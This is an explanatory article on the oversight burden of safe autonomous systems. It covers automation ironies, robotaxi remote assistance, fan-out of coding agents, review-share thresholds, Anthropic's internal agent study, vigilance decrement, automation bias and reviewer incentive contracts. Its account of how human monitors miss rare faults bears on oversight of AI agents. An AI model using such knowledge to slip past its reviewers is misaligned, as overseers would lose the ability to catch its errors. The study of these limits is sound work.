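# The attention cost of overseeing autonomous systems that are already safe

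## What it means for an autonomous system to be safe and still need supervision

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include computer-controlled chemical plants, driverless taxis and AI agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools as they go. Nearly all autonomous systems have an operator, a person responsible for running the system and stepping in when it needs help. The system's oversight burden is the total time and mental effort it requires from the operator. The attention cost of a single demand, such as a question that arrives during other work, is the share of that burden the demand creates, including the work it interrupts.

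Researchers mostly treat supervision as a way to prevent harm. Systems whose failures hurt nobody also often keep their operators busy, though the reason is less obvious.

### How automation turns a doer into a supervisor

The problem is older than AI agents. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the first full statement of it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial process plants and included some examples from the flight deck. She criticized designers who see operators as unreliable and try to remove them. These designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Nobody planned the remaining tasks as a job, and often nobody has thought about how to support the person doing them.

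Bainbridge sorted the tasks that automation leaves to the operator into two kinds. The operator monitors the automatic system, and when it goes wrong, the operator takes over or calls someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without practice. It also requires knowing what the plant is doing at that moment, which takes time to work out. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to take over an automated plant in a hurry doesn't have that time.

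Monitoring is harder than it sounds. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," because the company installed the computer to make decisions better than a person can, and then asks a person to check them. The operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry raised several of the same worries as Bainbridge in a 1980 paper about airline pilots. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counted 564 scholarly works citing their paper by late 2016, compared with 1,800 citing Bainbridge's. Strauch attributed much of her influence to how widely her argument applies.

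Most of Bainbridge's operators, though, have to keep faults from causing accidents. She dealt with the milder situation in one sentence, saying that a plant should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. That takes care of the emergency, but someone still has to work out why the plant stopped and restart it. With a system that stops often, this can be most of the job.

### What "technically safe" covers

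A system is technically safe if, within stated conditions, no failure causes unacceptable harm even when no person reacts in time.

The word "unacceptable" follows the usage of safety engineering. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss. So someone has to decide beforehand which losses are unacceptable, and a wasted night of computing usually isn't one of them.

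The "stated conditions" matter just as much. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson recalls that the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe in that rocket, but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. She also warns that virtually every accident she has examined involved a system with a risk assessment showing that the accident would not happen. "Technically safe" is therefore a claim about a design that can turn out to be false.

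The last clause of the definition allows people to react, but the safety argument may not depend on their doing so. American nuclear law now contains a similar idea. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created a class of power plant called a self-reliant-mitigation facility. Under *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, such a plant must meet its safety criteria "without reliance upon human action for credited event mitigation". The NRC is stricter than the definition above in one respect, because it also requires that credible human errors cannot disable the safety features.

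Four other properties resemble technical safety but are distinct from it. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that very reliably makes chemicals while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood. A system can also be safe but unreliable, like a machine that shuts down harmlessly every hour. Correctness means matching the specification, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the specification says that a train's doors may open only when the train has stopped in line with a platform. Software that follows this rule exactly will trap passengers if the train catches fire in a tunnel.

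A device can be well understood and still dangerous. Everyone understands what a gun does, but firing one in a crowded shopping mall is dangerous. A system can also be safe without being understood, since an AI agent that cannot affect anything outside its own sealed computer can be harmless even if it is quite opaque. Trust is even less closely tied to safety. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge assuming that a crew member had closed the bow doors, which could not be seen from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light there. They were open, and 193 people died. Bainbridge, by contrast, knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch it to manual. She connected this with how much people's skills matter to them, and mentioned no fault in the plant.

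### Three cases

A car may drive itself but need the person at the wheel to take over when heavy rain blinds its sensors. Such a car does not meet the definition, however good its record, because its safety depends on someone watching. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out that this dependence is easy to overlook. They imagine the owner of such a car using it to transport children, with no one at the wheel to take over.

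Driverless taxis generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure, according to Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University (Fortune, 2025). On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs a taxi fleet. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. In some cases, the late answers added to the congestion. Koopman saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software.

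Whether the taxis were still technically safe depends on where they stopped. A taxi waiting at the kerb harms nobody, but it might do harm if it stops in the path of a fire engine. Waymo cited the need to keep clear of emergency vehicles when it paused the service. Stopping when unsure is a safe policy only where the system can wait without doing harm, which, as Bainbridge noted, an aircraft in flight cannot do.

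A safe autonomous system can still need supervision because its work may be harmless but useless. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set 16 AI agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. According to Anthropic, the agents chose their own tasks in fresh containers (isolated software environments), and a loop started a new session whenever one ended. At one stage, all 16 got stuck on the same bug, according to the press report *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe every agent seeing the same bug, editing the same code and making the others' work useless.

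A group of agents could spend a whole night like this and still meet the definition. Nothing breaks, so the problem may trigger no alarm, which would make this a silent failure (one that produces no signal to the people or machines meant to respond). A person had to notice the problem and think of a solution. Carlini got the agents moving by having an established compiler handle most of the files, so that each agent could work on a different bug.

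### Twenty agents and a missing premise

A team might run 20 AI agents every night to update software dependencies, the third-party packages that its programs rely on. The agents work on copies of the code in an isolated environment with a spending cap and no route to the live product. An agent that is in doubt stops and leaves a question for the morning. The overnight run is technically safe because, as long as the isolation holds, nothing that happens can do serious damage, even if the whole team is asleep.

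That claim applies only inside the isolated environment. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, studied 117,062 dependency changes by agents and people. The agents selected versions already known to be vulnerable in 2.46% of cases, a kind of mistake that evaluations focused on passing tests don't detect. Such a version harms nobody in the team's isolated copy, but it might in the live product. Reviewing the updates before release is therefore safety work, and it is still needed when the overnight run itself is safe.

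Even with that review set aside, a safe run can leave its operators with plenty to do. A run is safe if no failure causes unacceptable harm, even if nobody reacts. That would leave operators with little to do only if they spent nearly all their time preventing harm, and they don't. Suppose eight agents have stopped by morning, each with a question that takes 15 minutes to understand and answer. Answering them all takes two hours, even though there is never any prospect of harm. The team could safely ignore all eight questions, but then those agents' updates would not happen.

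The NRC evidently does not accept the missing premise. Its self-reliant plants need no human action to meet their safety criteria, but eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires enough operators to monitor the reactors continually and to keep someone responsible at all times. It also lists eight duties that operators must be qualified to perform, including judging whether equipment is operable, directing maintenance staff and notifying the authorities. A nuclear plant is an extreme example, and a regulator might require staff out of caution alone, but much of the list is ordinary plant operation.

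When a system is safe, nobody on the team has to wake up at night to prevent a disaster, and its questions can wait until morning. But the way the team gets this safety also creates work. Leveson describes a conflict, common in engineering design, between falling back to a fail-safe state and continuing the job at greater risk. An agent that stops when in doubt always takes the safer option, and each time it stops, a person has to deal with the unfinished job.

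### Oversight, control and the quality of signals

Manheim and Homewood would call some of the team's work control and some of it oversight. They use "control" for operational measures taken before or during a system's run to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or through policy and governance, and aims to detect and repair failures and create incentives to avoid future ones. Control requires either limits defined in advance or a person who judges on the spot what to allow, while oversight requires someone who understands the system well enough to recognise a failure.

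The isolated environment and the rule about stopping are both forms of control. An operator who answers a stopped agent is exercising control directly, while one who goes through last month's updates to find the bad ones is doing oversight. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can meaningfully oversee an AI system's changes to complex software in real time, since even the developers often do not understand the effects. If they are right, the team is better off relying on the isolated environment than paying someone to watch the agents work.

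The distinction between oversight and control is blurry. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active oversight", in which a person monitors the system live and triggers control when needed. They show that a factory line with a human inspector can pass for either a machine under oversight or a single system with control inside it, depending on how management describes it. The choice usually matters little as long as the documentation is clear. But it matters a lot for technical safety, where people have to be excluded from the system's boundary because almost any machine can be called safe if its inspector counts as part of the system.

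*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more broadly, as deliberate monitoring and intervention to reduce risk, including corrections in real time. "Oversight burden" is broader still, since it also includes work that reduces no risk. A stopped agent takes the same 15 minutes of its operator's time whether the operator's answer counts as control or as oversight.

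Whether those 15 minutes were worth spending depends on how well the system's signals correspond to real problems. A false alarm is a signal raised when nothing is wrong, such as when an agent stops over an update that was fine. A miss is a real problem that goes undetected, such as when an agent installs a vulnerable version and reports success, and no check catches it. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that involve a real problem.

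The base rate of vulnerabilities strongly affects what share of a checker's alarms are false. At the 2.46% rate that Singla and colleagues found, about 25 of every 1,000 updates are vulnerable. If an automatic checker flags 90% of the vulnerable updates and mistakenly flags 5% of the sound ones, it will raise about 22 true alarms and 49 false ones. More than two-thirds of its alarms are then false, even though it classifies about 95% of the updates correctly. If the agents improve and introduce vulnerabilities a tenth as often, the same checker will raise about 52 alarms per 1,000 updates, and only two of them will be real.

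## What oversight burden consists of and how it is measured

The team spent two hours in the morning answering questions from the eight agents that had stopped overnight. Those hours are easy to count because each question has a beginning and an end. Much of the other oversight work is harder to see, and some of it leaves no record.

### The parts of the burden

Overseeing a system includes watching it run, answering its requests and checking its finished work. Before doing any of these, a person often has to work out what state the system is in, such as which of 20 agents are done, which one is stuck and what it has already tried. People also look at a system just for reassurance, as when someone opens the dashboard in the evening, finds nothing wrong and closes it. Someone also has to build the dashboard, fix it and adjust it when the agents change.

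In practice these parts overlap. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. The developers missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, lost track of which session was working on which feature, and struggled to resume work after an interruption. They coped by combining terminal windows, log files and custom dashboards, but these makeshift setups broke easily and were tiring to use. One developer, who ran five or six agents at a time, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

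Checking for reassurance is probably the hardest part of the oversight burden to measure, because an operator who finds nothing wrong has nothing to log and may not think of the check as work.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) divides the work differently, into four kinds of oversight, based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. "A priori control" means setting limits before handing over a task, for example by listing things the agent may never delete. In "co-planning", the developer and the agent draft a plan and break the task into small pieces. "Real-time monitoring" is watching the agent and stepping in, and "post hoc review" is checking and correcting what it produced.

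Monitoring and review match two of the parts above. A priori control and co-planning match none, because they happen before the agent starts. They are still part of the burden, and developers spend time planning partly to save themselves review and repair later. The four kinds don't include reassurance or working out the system's state. The interview questions may explain some of this. The researchers asked what developers did before, during and after a run, and developers could easily forget to mention a glance at a dashboard at bedtime.

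The developers rarely watched their agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers assigned small tasks, which agents finish quickly. Review came up most often in the interviews. After each correction, developers felt they had to reread all the code because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. One developer spent quite a while working out unfamiliar code just to change a font size.

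Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews also produced no timings, so they can't show how much of a working day each kind of oversight takes.

### Minutes, effort and interruptions

The simplest measure of oversight burden is minutes spent. It works well for answering requests but badly for oversight that people do alongside another task. An operator may write code for an hour while giving some of their attention to three agents, and a timesheet will show only an hour of coding.

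Questionnaires capture some of the burden that time measurements leave out. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After finishing a task, a person rates it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they did. In the full version, the person also compares all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings. Many researchers skip the weights and take a plain average.

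A NASA-TLX score is useful for comparing two ways of doing the same job but much less useful for budgeting, because nobody can convert a score of 60 into hours or wages.

Time and effort can also move in opposite directions, so measuring time alone can make harder work look easier. In a 2008 experiment, Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke had 48 people answer emails with and without interruptions. Excluding the time spent on the interruptions themselves, people finished in a little over 20 minutes when interrupted, compared with nearly 23 when not, but they reported more stress, frustration and time pressure.

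The most frequently quoted figure about interruptions comes from Mark's earlier fieldwork in offices. In 2005, Mark, Victor González and Justin Harris reported that people took about 25 minutes on average to return to interrupted work that they resumed the same day. The workers were mostly doing other tasks in between, so the figure does not measure lost time, though people often read it that way.

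Resumption time is a narrower measure of how long a person takes to get going again after coming back to a task. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber examined about 10,000 recorded sessions by 86 programmers and found that they started editing within a minute in only about one session in ten. Usually they looked around the code first to remember where they had been.

The timing of the questions therefore matters for the team with eight stopped agents. If the questions arrived one by one during the day, and getting back into other work took another ten minutes each time, they would take three hours and 20 minutes instead of two hours.

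### The share of work that a person must review

Minutes and questionnaires measure how much oversight people do, but not how much a system needs. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate that need as the share of an agent's output that a person must review for the agent and reviewer together to be reliable enough. They call the method READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment.

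Their test case is a medical audit. An agent reads a patient's record and answers a question about it, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also states how confident it is. If the confidence reaches a chosen threshold, the answer goes through, and otherwise it goes to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

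where c is the share of answers that go through without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the reviewer's success rate. Raising the threshold sends more cases to the reviewer, which costs more but usually makes the arrangement more reliable. The aim is to find the threshold that meets a reliability target with the least review.

Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases. They chose each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, a system had to reach the target at the lower end of a 95% confidence bound, which is stricter than reaching it on average.

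Two of the systems were almost equally accurate when they worked alone. GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the cases in the first half right, and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. But to pass at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. GPT-5.4 would rank slightly higher on an accuracy leaderboard, but it needed 96 more reviews per 1,000 cases.

The difference comes from how well each system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Applying the formula to the published results gives a success rate of about 84% for answers that passed Sonnet 5's threshold and about 78% for those that passed GPT-5.4's. If two agents are equally accurate, the one whose confidence better predicts its errors takes up less of its reviewer's time.

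These percentages depend on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that a human reviewer would get 90% of the cases right. No human reviewed the cases. Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers were right about 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need them to be right about 81% of the time.

The results at a single target are also erratic. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were right. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed human review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the reliability target by a wide margin. Gemini-3.1-Pro's stated confidence took only five values in the whole test, and none of the possible thresholds met the target, so every case went to a human.

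A target of 76% is also modest, only about three points above what GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 achieved alone. With a target of 85%, reviewers had to check more than 90% of every system's cases. The method as applied here counts cases rather than effort. The cases an agent is unsure about may well take longest to review, so reviewing 30% of the cases could take much more than 30% of the time.

### How many systems one person can supervise

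Fan-out is the number of systems one person can supervise at once. Researchers in human-robot interaction estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without human attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to get it working again.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With 20 minutes of neglect time and four of interaction time, the fan-out is 20 / 4 + 1 = 6. While one robot works alone for 20 minutes, the operator can spend four minutes on each of five others and return to the first just as it needs help.

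The meaning of "acceptably" depends on the system. If a car needs someone ready to take over, neglecting it for too long can cause a crash. When a technically safe system is neglected for too long, the work only stops, so the formula describes how many such systems a person can keep productive.

Six is the best case, because the formula leaves out the time an operator needs to regain context. *ParallelPilot*'s developers had to regain context whenever they returned to a session. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that people in monitoring roles also need time to reconstruct a system's state before they can intervene. If that takes two minutes, the real interaction time is six minutes and the fan-out falls to 4.3, so the operator can manage four systems. If it takes four minutes, the operator can manage only three.

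The formula also assumes that the systems take turns, which they generally don't. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes two coding agents that have paused to wait for the same person. One agent's question is which time zone defines a business day. In the paper's model, the person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period, so a question that an agent could have settled by itself may delay one that only the person can answer. Asking early can help because an agent may be able to continue with other parts of its task while it waits.

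Suppose an operator runs six agents, each of which works for an average of 20 minutes before needing an average of four minutes of help, and both times vary at random. By a standard queueing calculation, an agent that needs help waits almost six minutes on average before the operator gets to it. About four agents are working at any moment, compared with five if they took perfect turns. Yet the operator has nothing to do for nearly a fifth of the time, because requests sometimes bunch up and sometimes don't come at all. If the operator also needs two minutes to regain context for each request, the average wait rises to nearly 13 minutes, and only about three agents are working.

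The numbers developers report are in this range. Eight of the 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed typically ran three sessions at once, and most of the group ran between two and four. If three is the most they can handle, the formula implies that a coding agent needs a minute of attention for every two minutes it works alone. But fan-out depends heavily on the task, and one developer gave small, isolated problems to 20 agents in the cloud.

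Long and colleagues then tested a planning tool and dashboard with 16 developers on short coding tasks. With the tool, the developers completed work 63% faster and supervised one more agent at their peak, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents that had gone wrong. A higher fan-out therefore doesn't mean better oversight.

### Remote assistants and robotaxis

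Robotaxis can drive much longer than 20 minutes without help, so one person should be able to assist many of them. If a car needs a person for a given share of the time, the formula reduces to one divided by that share.

In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, said its cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. At that rate, one assistant who was always busy could support 25 to 50 cars, a number called the fan-out. Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Some spare capacity is to be expected, since a car stopped in traffic can't wait long for an assistant to become free.

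Waymo's ratio of cars to remote assistants is higher. In February 2026 the company told a US senator that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per assistant, but fewer on the road, because some of the fleet is always charging or parked.

A ratio of cars to staff that works on an ordinary day can fail when many cars need help for the same reason, as happened to Waymo in the San Francisco power cut. Hiring for the average number of requests does not help much then.

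Counting cars per remote assistant also leaves out the other people involved in running robotaxis. The world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles, according to *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). Salvador also reports research suggesting that robotaxi services redistribute human work across a different set of roles.

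### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Few companies publish figures on how much attention overseeing agents takes, but Anthropic did in October 2026. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked.

*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the full study, says the researchers counted agent hours only from sessions that employees had started themselves and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They added up the time of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, so ten subagents running side by side for an hour count as ten hours. They calculated human hours by multiplying the number of employees by 40 hours a week. The ratio of agent hours to human hours was 19 to one in the research organisation. These counts don't show that agents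 did six times as much useful work as people.

Agents spent about 80% of their elapsed session time waiting for a person's input, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

However, the 80% measures the agents' time, and we can infer little from it about the employees' time. An agent that stops while its user is at lunch adds an hour of waiting but no extra work. Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. This is a serious gap, because if an idle agent costs almost nothing, it can make sense to start more agents than one can attend to and let them queue. In an earlier survey of its staff, Anthropic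 found that 27% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would have done otherwise, such as nice-to-have dashboards. If an agent sits idle during such a task, the business may lose nothing.

Waiting does more harm when an urgent request is stuck behind a trivial one. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. The person has to look at each request to find out whether it is urgent.

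The study also estimates how long employees would need to read everything their agents write. Hochstein gives the figures by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---:|---:|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, so engineers could not keep up even if they read nonstop. The 424-hour estimate assumes 0.75 words per token (the unit in which language models produce text) and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so it covers more than six million words.

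An engineer who spent half of a 40-hour week reading would get through less than 5% of this output. Nobody has to read all of it, and the figures don't measure how much people do read, but they show how selective people have to be. READY's thresholds are meant to pick out the parts most worth reading, which requires a good signal of where the mistakes are.

Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", which includes building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring groups of agents. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive Claude sessions, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. Some employees have set up an agent to sort through other agents' requests.

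These percentages are shares of sessions, though Hochstein treats them as an estimate of time spent. An automatic classifier read 2,000 one-line summaries of chats and judged whether each was meta-work. The category includes some work that is hardly oversight, such as writing reusable instructions that make an agent better at its job. It also misses oversight outside chats with Claude, so an employee who spends an hour looking at a dashboard adds nothing to the 22%. The rise probably reflects more time spent managing agents, but the 22% doesn't show that employees spend a fifth of their working week on it.

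All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the agents it studied. It has not released the raw data, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. The company also tripled in size within a year, which makes it hard to separate the effects of agents from those of growth. For example, the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because of growth.

Wilmers and colleagues think Anthropic could be an early indicator of what will happen elsewhere because it has organised so much of its work around AI, but that also makes it unusual. One employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything. Employees at a company without that pressure might start far fewer agents and have far less to read.

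## Why watching a system that rarely fails is hard

Operators who have time to read only a fraction of what their agents write will find nothing wrong with most of what they do read. People are bad at finding rare faults in long stretches of normal operation. Psychologists explain this by the limits of attention, and economists by the observer's incentives.

### The vigilance decrement

People detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch for them, an effect called the vigilance decrement. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from a US National Research Council book, this happened to Britain's Royal Air Force during the Second World War. Airborne radar observers looking for German submarines missed more blips on their screens the longer they watched, even though they had extensive training and every reason to try hard. The air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth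 to study the problem.

In Mackworth's test, observers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one per second, and reported the occasional double step. Each half hour of the two-hour session had 12 double steps among roughly 1,800 steps. In the results he published in 1948, observers caught about 84% of the double steps in the first half hour, 74% in the second, and 72% in the last. In later studies of other tasks, detection rates typically stopped falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the drop came in the first 15.

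Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling staff to concentrate after they miss a fault is therefore unlikely to help.

Watching a system can be hard work even when the operator does nothing visible. Researchers long regarded it as undemanding and blamed lapses in attention on understimulation. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews rejected both ideas in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), after reviewing workload ratings, neural measures and studies of stress. People felt less engaged and more distressed after keeping watch, especially when the task was difficult. Grier et al. (2003) had likewise linked the lapses to a decline in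 mental resources rather than in arousal. "If you're sitting there watching the system and it's doing great, it's very tiring," the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner says in Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits*.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the decrement. Helton and Russell (2015) describe a long-running dispute between theories of boredom and theories of overload, along with attempts to combine them. Researchers also disagree about what declines. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or less willing to report a signal they are unsure about. In many studies false alarms fall along with correct detections, which points to growing reluctance. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that observers may be learning how rare the signals are. If so, part of the decrement is a sensible adjustment to the base rate.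 But false alarms and detections would also fall if people looked away or started daydreaming.

### Whether the laboratory results carry over

Mackworth's observers watched one display for one simple signal and had nothing else to do. A person supervising AI agents reads text, compares it with what they asked for, and can take breaks, so their performance may not drop by ten points after half an hour as the observers' did.

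Some experiments with more complicated tasks support this objection. In the 1960s, Jack Adams and his colleagues had people monitor six to 36 sources at once for several hours, and their performance declined little or not at all. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider found in 1981 that people who had practised a detection task until it became automatic performed steadily throughout. Real jobs also include phone calls and breaks, both of which helped Mackworth's observers.

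Other evidence suggests that real monitoring is no easier. This line of research began with trained observers failing at a real task in wartime. Adams's observers missed plenty of signals, even though they didn't get worse over time. When Harry Jerison gave people three displays to watch instead of one, the decline began with the first signal. People also detect signals less accurately when they are rare, and most real faults are much rarer than laboratory signals. Mackworth's clock produced 24 signals an hour, while an operator may wait weeks for a serious fault.

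The evidence suggests that people will miss some rare faults, but it doesn't show how many or how soon. The timing may not matter much for AI agents, because the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents live. They had other work to do, which creates a different problem from missing faults while watching.

### Complacency and automation bias

In this field, complacency means monitoring an automated system less than it warrants because one assumes it is working. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people worked at a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants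 were supposed to notice.

For some participants, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant share were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the automation missed.

This experiment compared constant automation with variable automation, and the constant condition included a routine that was consistently poor. Although people often cite the experiment as evidence that better automation gets less scrutiny, a more cautious reading is that people stop checking a system whose behaviour never changes, whatever its quality.

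When monitoring was the participants' only task, they noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation varied. So complacency seems to depend on competition from other work, such as when a developer writes code while three agents run. Removing the other work doesn't guarantee good monitoring, though, since Mackworth's observers had only one task and their performance still declined.

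Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It produces two types of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid raised no alarm, as when a developer releases a vulnerable update that an automatic checker passed. In a commission error, a person follows bad advice, as when a developer rejects a sound update that the checker flagged. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

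However, people do not always defer to machines. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by the economist Alex Moehring and others. The AI tool was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those who could use it did no better on average than those who couldn't. Radiologists with the tool tended to give its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement.

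### The automation conundrum

In 2017 Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, connected several of these findings in an argument she called the automation conundrum. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, restate it, and it has three premises:

1. As a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, its operators pay less attention to it.
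2. Operators who pay less attention have poorer situation awareness, meaning they know less about what the system is doing and what it will do next.
3. Operators with poor situation awareness are less able to take over when the system fails.

It follows that improving a system makes its operators less able to deal with the failures that remain.

It is plausible that reliability reduces attention, but the 1993 experiment only partly supports this, and only for people with other work to do. Attention and awareness are linked almost by definition, although a clear display lets an operator learn more from a short look. Saghafian and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed about 27 seconds to recover from another activity before they could take control. Bainbridge observed that lack of practice makes taking over harder. Whether 27 seconds is too long depends on the system. Casner notes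 in Scientific American that a driver may have one second to react, while a pilot eight miles up usually has several minutes.

Even if all three premises are true, a more reliable system can still be the better choice. Suppose a system fails in 50 of every 1,000 runs and its attentive operator catches 90% of the failures, so five get through. An improved system fails once in 1,000 runs and its inattentive operator catches only 40% of failures, so on average 0.6 get through. That is about an eighth as many uncaught failures, even though the operator has become much worse at catching them. The conundrum is a reason not to count on the operator, which matters most where a single uncaught failure is unacceptable.

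### What it costs to keep a reviewer checking

A reviewer with perfect concentration might still decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Suppose each check costs the reviewer c in time and effort. A share p of items contains an error, and a check catches an error with probability d when there is one. One check then catches pd errors on average. If the reviewer earns a reward r for each error caught, checking pays only if

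r × p × d ≥ c, or r ≥ c / (pd)

Suppose a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. If one item in 20 is wrong, the reward for each error caught has to be at least 2 / (0.05 × 0.8) = $50 for checking to be worth the cost. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the reward has to be at least 2 / (0.001 × 0.8) = $2,500, which is 50 times as much.

The employer still pays an average of $2 per check, because the reward is 50 times larger but comes 50 times less often. The reviewer, however, now goes an average of 1,250 checks between rewards instead of 25, and most people would want extra pay for such an erratic income.

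If the employer pays for correct results instead of for catches, its cost per item rises from about $50 to about $2,500. Checking an item raises the chance that it ends up correct by only pd, so the bonus for a correct item must also be at least c / (pd). Nearly all items are correct anyway, so the employer pays that bonus on nearly every one.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result and treat Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. In their model, the employer cannot see how hard the reviewer works and pays according to whether the finished items are correct. The reviewer knows the payment rule and the AI's error rate, p, cares only about money and effort, and can submit the AI's answer unchanged. Extra effort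 catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. If pay is proportional to the number of correct items and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the employer's expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p.

Yin and colleagues show that even under more elaborate payment rules based on accuracy, the required payment grows without limit as errors become rarer. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, though, the lower limit on payment under these rules grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the error rate. It rises about 2.3-fold as the error rate falls from one in 20 to one in 1,000. A well-designed contract might therefore be much cheaper than a simple bonus, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that a contract exists at that lower limit.

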